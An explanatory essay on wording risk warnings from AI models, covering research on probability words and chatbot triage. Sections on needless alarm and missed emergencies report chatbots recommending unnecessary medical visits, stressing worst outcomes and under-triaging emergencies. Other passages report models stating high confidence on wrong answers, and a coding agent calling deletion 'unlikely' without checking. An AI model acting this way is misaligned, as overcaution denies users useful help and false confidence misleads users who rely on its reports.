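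In the "which outcome" task, researchers show people a chart of possible outcomes and ask them to complete a sentence with an appropriate value. Jenkins, Harris and Lark report in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* that people tend to complete an "unlikely" sentence with a value beyond any in the chart, such as 12 km or more in the flood example, even though such an outcome has a 0% chance based on the chart. This extremity effect doesn't appear when the sentence uses a number alone, such as "There is a 20% chance".

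The misreading does appear with "unlikely (20%)", so the number in brackets evidently doesn't cancel the suggestion that the event will not happen. But Jenkins and colleagues report that reversing the order, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)", almost eliminates the misreading. Someone who reads the number first may use it to interpret the word, rather than the reverse.

The mixed format doesn't always do worse than a number alone. In *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, it produced more accurate estimates, although people again tended to choose values at the high end of the chart for both words and mixed phrases. This may be because the correct value for a 20% chance is itself fairly high, so a word that pushes people upwards can help those who would otherwise choose a value in the middle.

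It is also unclear how far the extremity effect extends beyond this task. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen challenge the earlier work and conclude that people prefer to predict middling outcomes, though they still overestimate how likely those outcomes are. Users of an AI assistant seldom have to fill in a blank, because the assistant names the outcome. The effect matters more when a user asks how high a fever might go or how long a recovery might take, and has to work out which values "unlikely" excludes.

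### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

"Unlikely" and "a small chance" can stand for the same probability, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening and "a small chance" draws attention to it happening. This difference is called directionality. Most of the climate panel's terms for probabilities up to 66% are negative, like "unlikely". Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) tested positive terms for the same ranges, replacing "unlikely" with "a small probability" and "about as likely as not" with "evenly probable".

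In slides that summarise this research, Juanchich (2024) describes a task in which people learned about the risk of a landslide and then had to decide on an evacuation. The positive terms led to safer decisions and more trust.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when the forecast used a negative term such as "unlikely" instead of a positive one such as "a small probability". In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich says communities can't safely ignore a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise, but may be less aware of the risk when scientists call it "unlikely".

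A patient can overestimate a risk and may still take too few precautions. If the assistant says a reaction is "unlikely" and means 1%, the patient can read the word as 15% and still behave as if the reaction won't happen, because "unlikely" suggests it won't. Measuring only the patient's estimate would miss this effect on behavior.

Numbers also suggest what to do, but less strongly and less obviously than words. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) studied a financial adviser's forecast of whether a share price would rise substantially. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy. "About a 20% chance" is harder to interpret, since it could sound like a tip to buy if most shares have a much lower chance of such a rise. In their second experiment, the 601 participants thought that words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability,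 and that the reverse was true of numbers.

Choosing between a word and a number makes little difference for high probabilities, because "likely" and "70%" both suggest that the event will happen. The choice matters most for low probabilities, which are the subject of nearly all warnings about side effects.

The phrase "a small chance" encourages caution, which is useful if the reader is deciding whether to leave before a landslide. But the same caution may harm a patient with dangerously high blood pressure if it leads them to refuse a tablet, so assistants shouldn't always prefer that phrase. A number also influences the reader's decision, but less than either phrase does.

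### Credibility after the unlikely event happens

When an event with a 20% chance happens, people may think the forecaster was wrong to call it "unlikely", even though such events happen one time in five. Jenkins and colleagues tested this with 291 people who read about an erupting volcano. An expert predicted that the lava was unlikely to reach 3.5 km, and participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed. They then learned that the lava had gone further, and rated the expert again.

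The expert lost credibility in every format, most after "unlikely" and least after "20% likelihood". "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" reduced credibility significantly more than the number alone. When the number came before the word, people thought the forecast was significantly more correct than when they read only the word. In a second experiment, about a flood or a forest fire, "10–30% likelihood" preserved the expert's credibility as well as "20%" did.

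The experts in these scenarios were always unlucky. Collins and Mandel also included cases in which the unlikely event didn't happen, and the result reversed:

| What happened after a low-probability forecast | More credible format | Gap in first experiment | Gap in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Number | 0.96 standard deviations | 0.80 standard deviations |
| The event did not happen | Word | 0.80 standard deviations | 0.46 standard deviations |

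For high-probability forecasts, the format made no reliable difference. Directionality explains this pattern better than a general preference for numbers. "Unlikely" commits the speaker more firmly than a number does to the event not happening, so the speaker gets more blame if it happens and more credit if it doesn't.

Well-calibrated forecasters who care only about their reputation might therefore prefer words. Suppose that they describe events with a 25% chance, the figure in the second experiment, and that we can simply add up the gaps:

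average advantage of the word = 0.75 × 0.46 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.145 standard deviations

By this calculation, "unlikely" leaves users trusting the assistant more, on average, than a number does when the event has less than about a 37% chance. The calculation is rough because it treats a lost opportunity on the stock market like a disaster, and people may remember one disaster the assistant called unlikely much longer than several correct reassurances. But if a drug reaction affects 1 in 1,000 patients, 999 out of 1,000 users would find that the word was right. A developer who chose an assistant's wording by how much users trusted it afterwards could therefore choose "unlikely" even if most of those users had misread the risk.

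### What people decide

Format affects what people think a phrase means more clearly and consistently than it affects their decisions. Jenkins and colleagues found no reliable difference between formats in whether participants would evacuate a city or in how much more they would pay for home insurance after the unlikely event. Many who chose to evacuate said it was better to be safe than sorry, and the choice had no real consequences for them because the city was imaginary.

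Two other studies that Jenkins and colleagues cite did find effects, apparently in opposite directions. Peters and colleagues found that people were more willing to take a medicine when numbers described the risk of each side effect, which was always 14% or less. Doyle and colleagues found that more people recommended evacuation when numbers described the risk of a volcanic eruption, using ranges such as 73–83%.

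Both results make sense if people read words as closer to 50% than the speaker intended. A number then makes a small risk seem smaller and a large risk seem larger. Numbers made people less cautious about the medicine and more cautious about the volcano, as a better understanding of each risk should.

Words with a positive direction can have stronger effects. According to Juanchich's slides, 91% of people would recommend a treatment that had "a possibility" of working, but only 58% would recommend one with "a 30–35% chance". Direction may not explain the whole difference, since some people probably take "a possibility" to mean more than 35%.

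The severity of an outcome should affect people's decisions even when it doesn't affect how they interpret its probability. In a second experiment in Clelland's thesis, 621 people imagined having painful arthritis and considered a steroid with a 1 in 6 chance of causing acne. When the acne was severe, 35.7% refused the drug, compared with 19.5% when it was mild. That result doesn't suggest a misreading, because the same chance of a worse side effect is a better reason to refuse.

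### The case for words

Speakers often prefer words, while listeners generally prefer numbers. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies that found this pattern, and suggest that speakers like words partly because words are easier to produce and harder to prove wrong, though there are also better reasons to use them.

Some readers have difficulty with numbers. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people with better numerical skills agreed more closely with the NATO scale, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.24). Jenkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Gurmankin, Baron and Armstrong in which people trusted a doctor more when the doctor used numbers, but this advantage was smaller among people with weaker numerical skills. Such people may benefit less from numbers, but neither result shows that they understand words better. Most of Jenkins and colleagues' own participants scored high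 on numerical skill, so their findings may not apply to everyone who asks an assistant about a drug.

A number can also make the speaker seem to know more than they do. If three experts put the chance of a flood at 10%, 20% and 35%, "22%" looks like a measurement although nobody measured anything. "Unlikely" covers all three opinions. Budescu and colleagues accept this as a reason for the climate panel to use words, but suspect that readers disagree about the words more than the panel's authors disagree about the science. A quarter of their participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70% in a statement about past temperatures, and the researchers doubt that any of the panel's authors meant a figure that low.

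The case for using words instead of numbers is strongest when the speaker has no number to give. A doctor may know of a few reports of a reaction to a drug without knowing how many people took it. An AI assistant can be in the same position, but it can also produce a figure that no evidence supports. Readers will take an invented "3%" more literally than "possible", so the number would leave them worse informed even though it made the answer clearer.

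### Ranges and frequencies

A numerical range can express uncertainty. Budescu and colleagues recommend adjusting its width to the evidence, for example "likely (66–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80–90%)" for another. When the range beside "likely" was narrower, the range that participants thought the authors had in mind shrank from 32 to 19 percentage points.

A printed range also limits how far a worried reader can reasonably raise their estimate. A reader for whom guessing too low is four times as bad as guessing too high would choose 29% for a word that could mean anything from 5% to 35%, but 26% for a printed "10–30%". Severity can still raise the estimate above the 20% midpoint, but by at most 10 points instead of 15.

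Speakers don't seem to lose much credibility by giving a range instead of a single number. In a third experiment, Jenkins and colleagues compared "20%", "15–25%" and "10–30%" and found no reliable differences in credibility or worry. They cite other research in which ranges reduced understanding or made people more worried about cancer, so the finding may not hold for medical risks.

Frequencies such as "3 in 1,000" are another option, and are easier to read than "0.3%" for anyone who is unsure about decimals. But *1-in-X bias*, a study with 975 participants, found that "1 in 12" seemed more probable than the equivalent "3 in 36". In Clelland's Ebola experiment, people overestimated the risk by 21 points on average when the ratio began with 1 and by 11 points when it didn't. This 10-point difference was nearly twice as large as the difference between Ebola and Lyme disease. The two effects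 added together, so people overestimated the most when the risk of a severe disease was given as "1 in" some number.

The European Medicines Agency recommends that leaflets say "may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people", but people overestimate risks more when they are written as "1 in" some number. "Up to 10 in 10,000" should be overestimated less, although the experiment tested no risk smaller than 1.2%, and the choice of ratio didn't reliably change whether people would accept a vaccine or a drug. Keeping the second number the same throughout also makes risks easier to compare. A reader can see at once that 20 in 1,000 is more than 3 in 1,000, but has to work out that 1 in 50 is more than 1 in 333.

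## How should a model warn about medical, security and safety risks?

A warning should state separately how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, where the estimate comes from and what the reader should do. It should give the likelihood as a number if the model has a defensible one. Experiments with human speakers support using a number, but nobody seems to have tested this four-part layout on people who use an AI assistant, so the rest of this advice is mostly judgement. The wording matters more when a misreading would change what the reader does.

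### When a misreading changes a decision

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. Someone whose chance of the loss is p can expect to lose p × L without the precaution, so the precaution pays when

p × L > C

p > C / L

If a backup drive costs $50 and losing the files on a laptop would cost $1,000, the drive is worth buying when the chance of losing them is above 5%. An owner who misreads a 1% risk as 10% buys a drive that isn't worth the money, but one who misreads a 15% risk as 20% should buy the drive either way.

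A misreading that takes the reader across the threshold costs them the difference between C and p × L, where p is the true chance:

| True chance | Reading | Best choice | Reader's choice | Cost of the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Don't buy | Buy | $50 − $10 = $40 |
| 4% | 6% | Don't buy | Buy | $50 − $40 = $10 |
| 15% | 20% | Buy | Buy | $0 |
| 10% | 2% | Buy | Don't buy | $100 − $50 = $50 |

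In this example, a severity effect of 3 to 8 points would rarely matter. Most people read "unlikely" as 15% to 20%, which is above the 5% threshold even before they consider how bad the loss would be. The effect would matter more if the drive cost $200, because the threshold would then be 20%.

The threshold falls when the outcome gets worse and the precaution costs the same. If the laptop held $1 million worth of work, the $50 drive would be worth buying at any chance above 0.005%, so misreading a 1% risk as 10% wouldn't change the owner's decision. When a risk is grave and the precaution is cheap, the reader therefore needs to know about the precaution more than the exact probability. The formula assumes the precaution always works. If it prevents only half the losses, the threshold doubles.

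### Side effects and needless alarm

The precaution against a drug's side effects is often to refuse the drug, so C is the benefit the patient gives up. In the earlier example of a drug that prevents a heart attack in 2% of patients, the threshold for an equally serious side effect is 2%. A patient who reads the side effect's 0.1% risk as 1% still takes the drug, but one who reads it as 10% refuses.

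Fear of side effects is one of the main reasons people don't take their medicines, according to Smith, Webster and Rubin (2020) in *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions*. Like the leaflet trials, their review of 72 studies found that people have higher expectations of side effects when the risk is described in words than when it is given in numbers. Smith and colleagues recommend giving the frequency as a number.

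Expecting a symptom can also help cause it (the nocebo effect). People who expect symptoms from a sham pill or inhaler sometimes get them. In a study of children's flu vaccination that Smith and colleagues cite, parents' expectations were the strongest predictor of the side effects they later reported. An overstated warning could therefore harm patients who take the drug as well as those who refuse it.

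The evidence for this chain is incomplete, though. Experiments show that wording changes expectations, and other studies link expectations to symptoms, but some parents may have expected side effects because their child had reacted to a vaccine before. Yang and colleagues also found little evidence on whether wording affects how people take their medicines.

Adding a number to a misleading word isn't enough to correct the impression it gives. In the English survey by Webster and colleagues, 45% of people thought they were likely or very likely to get a side effect described as "common", even though they were also told that it affected up to 1 in 10. For "rare", given as up to 1 in 1,000, the share was 5.8%. An assistant could leave out "common" and keep the number.

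Chatbots can also alarm people by leaving out how rare a risk is. *Position* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Wong's team of two AI search tools, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity. When users asked about the complications of a medical procedure, the tools said complications were rare in at most 5% of answers and mentioned the procedure's benefits in at most 10%.

Guo's team argues that excessive caution in answers about health is itself dangerous, especially for people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). To illustrate this, they put 21 questions to the web versions of three chatbots in August 2025. The questions came from the past, present or imagined worries of two of the researchers, who have or had OCD. One of the researchers then labelled the answers without seeing which model had written them:

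| Share of answers that | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an unnecessary medical visit | 52% | 19% | 0% |
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 62% | 95% | 100% |
| Emphasized the worst outcome | 19% | 14% | 0% |

These figures are rough because they come from only 21 questions. The 95% interval for Gemini's rate of unnecessary visits runs from about 33% to 72%. As a check, a second person labelled ten of the answers and agreed with the first on all ten about unnecessary visits, but only one of the ten had that label, so this agreement shows little. The two people agreed on only four of the ten about whether an answer was balanced. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

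The individual answers are more informative than the percentages. One user, who wasn't sure whether a dog passing on the road had touched them, asked about rabies. Gemini advised treating any skin the dog's saliva might have reached and contacting medical authorities right away. GPT-5 and Qwen said the risk was very low, but neither considered that the question might come from health anxiety.

In another case, which Guo's team left out of the figures, a user had a small, deep wound from a softball bat and had heard that bats carry rabies. Gemini usually told the user to seek immediate medical attention, and Qwen gave similar advice. GPT-5 explained that only the animal can carry rabies.

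The decision threshold shows what is wrong with the advice about the dog. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms begin, so treatment is worthwhile even when the chance of infection is very low. If we value a life at $10 million and treatment costs $5,000, the threshold is a 1 in 2,000 chance of infection. The chance from a wild bat's bite may well be higher than that, but the chance from a dog that walked past is far lower, and the severity of rabies doesn't make infection more likely.

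Guo and colleagues list ways needless warnings could cause physical harm, such as by leading people to wash until they damage their skin, get unnecessary tests, or avoid a clinic for fear of contamination. They estimate from earlier studies that 30% to 50% of people who look up health questions online have health anxiety. But they didn't measure whether any chatbot's answer made a user more anxious or changed what the user did.

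They also consider the objection that too much caution does less harm overall than too little. They reply that developers choose caution because their models can't reliably distinguish serious cases from harmless ones, and that a model with better judgement could make fewer errors of both kinds. This is a good reason to improve the models, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do with a model that still confuses the cases. Guo's team accepts caution as a temporary compromise.

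### Missed emergencies

A trip to the emergency department takes time and money, but a missed emergency can be fatal. Suppose a visit costs $2,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million if the patient is seriously ill. The visit is worthwhile if the chance of serious illness is above 0.2%, or 1 in 500, so an assistant should recommend going well before an emergency becomes probable.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, recommends the right level of care. Doctors wrote 60 patient descriptions, and the team collected 960 answers by varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the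 emergency department.

It told patients to wait for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies. It also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 answers about minor complaints, but it sent none of those patients to the emergency department, so most of that excess caution would have led to an unnecessary doctor's appointment.

The 64 emergency answers came from only two illnesses, worsening asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 answers. With asthma, it identified a warning sign in the patient's blood gases but concluded that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Even if that is true, at a threshold of 1 in 500 the patient should go to hospital long before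 anyone can prove respiratory failure.

The failure rate also depends on how researchers ask for the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency descriptions, without the variations in race and other details, to six models. They got quite different results from three formats:

| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
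|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as an error recommended same-day care, though not in the emergency department. In 60% of the free-text answers, whether to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. A test with a single question and answer can't show what would have happened after the patient replied.

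Models sometimes did better when they could answer in free text. In an earlier experiment with a different description of asthma, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care only 4 times in 25, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text. A single failure rate for chatbots is therefore hard to defend. Conditional advice can still be useful if it depends on something the patient can check. Most people can tell whether they are too breathless to finish a sentence, for example, though few can measure the carbon dioxide in their blood.

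In later tests, chatbots still sometimes recommended too little urgency. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (July 2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots, without making them pick a category. On the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The researchers chose equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, so these aren't the rates ordinary users would experience.

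*Large language models for late-life depression*, from September 2026, reports that three chatbots gave advice that was not urgent enough more often than advice that was too urgent. The rates were 10.0% and 7.8% of answers for ChatGPT, 15.6% and 8.9% for Gemini, and 22.2% and 11.1% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. If a missed crisis is much worse than an unnecessary appointment, a well-designed assistant should err more often towards urgency.

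We know less about what happens to patients afterwards. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found rates of 2% to 17.2% for advice that was not urgent enough and 8% to 29% for advice that was too urgent. None of the studies it covers reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. That is somewhat reassuring, but some of the studies were small. In one, which had only 126 assessments, 60% of the users who got overly urgent advice intended to follow it.

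### What "critical" means for a software flaw

Computer security has separate public scores for how bad a software flaw is and how likely attackers are to use it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 or more are labeled "critical". The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains both.

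The separation isn't complete. A basic CVSS score combines the damage an attack could do with how easy the attack would be, for example whether an attacker needs a password. But an easy attack isn't necessarily a probable one, because attackers may have no interest in the product. Suppose a company has to decide which of two flaws to fix first. All the figures are invented:

| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
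|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.8 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |
| EPSS probability | 0.5% | 60% |
| Loss if attackers succeed here | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Probability × loss | $500 | $24,000 |

An assistant that calls A "critical" and B "high" implies that A should be fixed first, although B is the more pressing danger. The last row exaggerates both risks because EPSS gives the chance of an attack somewhere in the world, not on this company. If one attack in a hundred reached the company, the expected losses would be $5 for A and $240 for B. A repair that cost $100 in lost working time would then be worthwhile only for B.

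"Critical" describes how severe a vulnerability is, so a reader who wants to know the chance of an attack has to guess it from that. The research on human speakers suggests that many would guess too high, though none of it tested how people read a CVSS label or an EPSS percentage. An administrator who sees dozens of "critical" alerts a week might instead start to ignore them, as users may do with any routine warning.

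EPSS figures can mislead too. FIRST also publishes each flaw's percentile, or rank among all scored flaws, and a flaw with a 1% probability can rank above most others. A user who sees "90th percentile" may think an attack is 90% likely. The scores change daily, so one that a model recalls from its training data may be months out of date. The assistant should look up the current score and give its date.

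### A yellow flame and a delete command

Suppose a user says that the flame in their gas boiler has turned from blue to yellow and that they have a headache, and the assistant replies that carbon monoxide poisoning is "unlikely". The yellow flame can mean that the gas isn't burning completely and is producing carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell and can kill people in their sleep.

If turning off the boiler, leaving the house and calling an engineer costs $200, and we again value a life at $10 million, the threshold for acting is 1 in 50,000. Any percentage a reader is likely to give for "unlikely" is far above that. If the severity of the outcome led a user to read "unlikely" as 20% instead of 15%, they still ought to do the same thing.

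But "unlikely" may still reassure the user enough to go to bed with the boiler on, so the assistant should begin by telling them to get out of the house.

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that runs commands on a user's computer, says that a clean-up command is "unlikely" to delete data the user needs. If a backup costs $20 of the user's time and the data is worth $20,000, the backup is worth making when the chance of losing the data is above 0.1%. A user who takes "unlikely" to mean 15% makes the backup, while one who takes it as reassurance approves the command without one.

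Small chances also add up when an agent acts often. If each command has a 0.5% chance of destroying something important, and the commands are independent, the chance of at least one loss in 200 commands is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%

Each of the 200 commands is unlikely to do damage, but a user who approves them one at a time never sees a warning about the risk of the whole session. The agent should state that risk as well as the risk of the next command.

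An agent can often check a risk instead of estimating it. Before running a command that might delete the only copy of a file, it can usually list the files in the folder and check for backups. "Unlikely to delete data" may look like an event hedge when it means "I haven't checked". The boiler is different because the assistant can't inspect it.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes human safety and human rights as paramount to the company's mission. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" among the spec's guideline-level rules, which are defaults that context can override. The same list includes a separate rule about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm.

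Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has. Claude shouldn't give vague answers to placate people, or create a false impression through selective emphasis or misleading implications. It should be tactful, but it shouldn't tell even white lies.

These rules are relevant to both explanations of the severity effect. If Claude follows them, a user who suspects that "possibly" is a kind way of saying "probably" will usually be wrong. And if Claude can predict that patients will read "rare" as 10%, calling a 0.1% risk "rare" without a number arguably gives them a false impression, even though the word is officially correct. That conclusion isn't in the constitution's passages on honesty, which set out what Claude should convey but don't discuss how readers turn words into percentages.

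Anthropic's guidance on how Claude should weigh potential harms lists the probability of a harm separately from its severity, and counts whether the harm is reversible as part of severity. This list is for deciding whether to provide information or take an action. It would help a coding agent decide whether to run a delete command, but it doesn't cover how to word a warning about that command.

The document also warns against excessive caveats and against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the response that is best across all of them. This fits the decision threshold well. If 30 of 1,000 people who describe the same breathlessness have an emergency, sending everyone to hospital at $2,000 each costs $2 million and prevents losses of $30 million. Sending 1,000 people to hospital because they saw a dog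 walk past helps nobody if none of them has rabies.

One passage could conflict with always stating a number. It says that someone with a serious diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, and that Claude should gently find out what they want to know. That is reasonable in a conversation about a prognosis, but it would not justify leaving out the odds when the patient has to decide whether to take a drug, or omitting a warning that calls for immediate action.

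### A published number, an estimated range or words

A published number is usually the best choice, because users can check it and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The assistant should say which people the number covers and over what period. A risk of "2 in 1,000" could apply to the first month on a drug or to a lifetime of taking it. The number may also be too low for a particular user, such as someone whose face has already swollen on a similar drug. The assistant should say so, even if it can't say by how much.

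If no published number fits, the model can give its own estimate as a range, such as "my rough estimate is 2% to 10%", and explain what it based the estimate on. The range should reflect how uncertain the estimate is. A range based only on the spread of the model's repeated answers would be much too narrow if the model made the same mistake every time.

When the evidence doesn't support even a range, the model should describe the risk in words and say why it has no number. "There are a few reports of this reaction, but nobody knows how many people took the drug" is more informative than "possible". When the evidence does support a number, the model should give it even if the outcome is severe, although some models have been less likely to do so for severe conditions.

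The main objection to giving numbers is that a poorly calibrated model's numbers may mislead people more than its words do. Suppose a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 15% but takes any number at face value:

| True chance | Model's number | Threshold for acting | Reader who sees "unlikely" | Reader who sees the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | Acts needlessly | Rightly does nothing |
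| 10% | 2% | 5% | Rightly acts | Wrongly does nothing |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | Rightly acts | Wrongly does nothing |

In the last two rows, the vague word is safer only because the reader's overestimate happens to offset the model's underestimate of the risk. In the last row, the number leads to the worse decision even though it is less than 1 percentage point from the truth and the reader's interpretation of "unlikely" is 14 points away.

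There is evidence that models state high confidence even in their most serious errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot had to state its confidence along with its recommendation. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots underestimated. A user couldn't have used the ratings to tell which advice to doubt. However, the ratings expressed confidence in an answer, not how likely an event was. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a model's stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it.

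Using words instead of numbers doesn't correct a model's mistaken estimate. If a model wrongly estimates a risk at 2%, it may call it "very unlikely" and recommend doing nothing. Numbers at least let a developer check whether events the model puts at 2% happen about 2% of the time, which is much harder with words that have no fixed meaning. A sensible rule would be to let a model give its own probabilities only on the kinds of question where the developer has tested its calibration. Both this rule and the accuracy it should require are matters of judgement.

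### Four warnings rewritten

Each column below replaces a vague warning with the four parts. The figures are invented, and a real assistant would have to look them up or check them:

| | Blood-pressure tablet | Software flaw | Gas boiler | Delete command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague warning | "Facial swelling is unlikely." | "This flaw is critical." | "Carbon monoxide is unlikely." | "This is unlikely to delete your data." |
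| Chance | "About 2 in 1,000 people get a swollen face, lips or tongue in their first year on this tablet." | "There is a 2% chance that attackers will exploit this flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. I don't know the chance for your server." | "I can't give you a reliable percentage from a description of the flame." | "The command will delete 214 files. I found backups of 211." |
| Severity | "The swelling can block your breathing." | "An attacker could take full control of your server." | "Carbon monoxide can kill you in your sleep, and you can't smell it." | "You couldn't recover the other 3, which include your customer list." |
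| Source | "The manufacturer's product information." | "Today's EPSS score and the CVSS description." | "Gas-safety advice treats a yellow boiler flame as a warning sign." | "I listed the files and checked the backup. I haven't run the command." |
| Action | "Before you start, tell your doctor if you have ever had this kind of swelling. If your tongue or throat swells, call an ambulance." | "Your server is open to the internet, so install the update tonight." | "Turn the boiler off, open the windows, go outside and call the gas emergency line. Get medical help for your headache." | "Copy the 3 files somewhere safe before you approve this." |

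The boiler warning should start with its last row, because the user may be breathing the gas while reading. The other three warnings can start with the chance, because the user has time to read it first.

Experiments with human speakers support putting the number in the sentence rather than in a separate table, and leaving out words such as "common" and "rare" that suggest a much higher chance than the number does. Writing "2 in 1,000" also avoids the "1 in X" form, which tends to make people overestimate the risk. Applying these results to an AI assistant's warnings is an inference.

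If a model states the severity separately, for example by saying that the swelling can block the user's breathing, the user doesn't have to guess it from the probability word. However, this may not reduce the effect of severity on users' probability estimates, and a vivid description could even increase it. Severity may raise estimates even when the odds are stated, as in Clelland's Ebola experiment.

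Whether to name the source is also a matter of judgement. A source lets a careful user check the number, but a user in a hurry may take "the manufacturer's product information" as proof that the assistant read it correctly. A developer could test this by showing people the same wrong number with and without a source, and counting how many notice the error each way.
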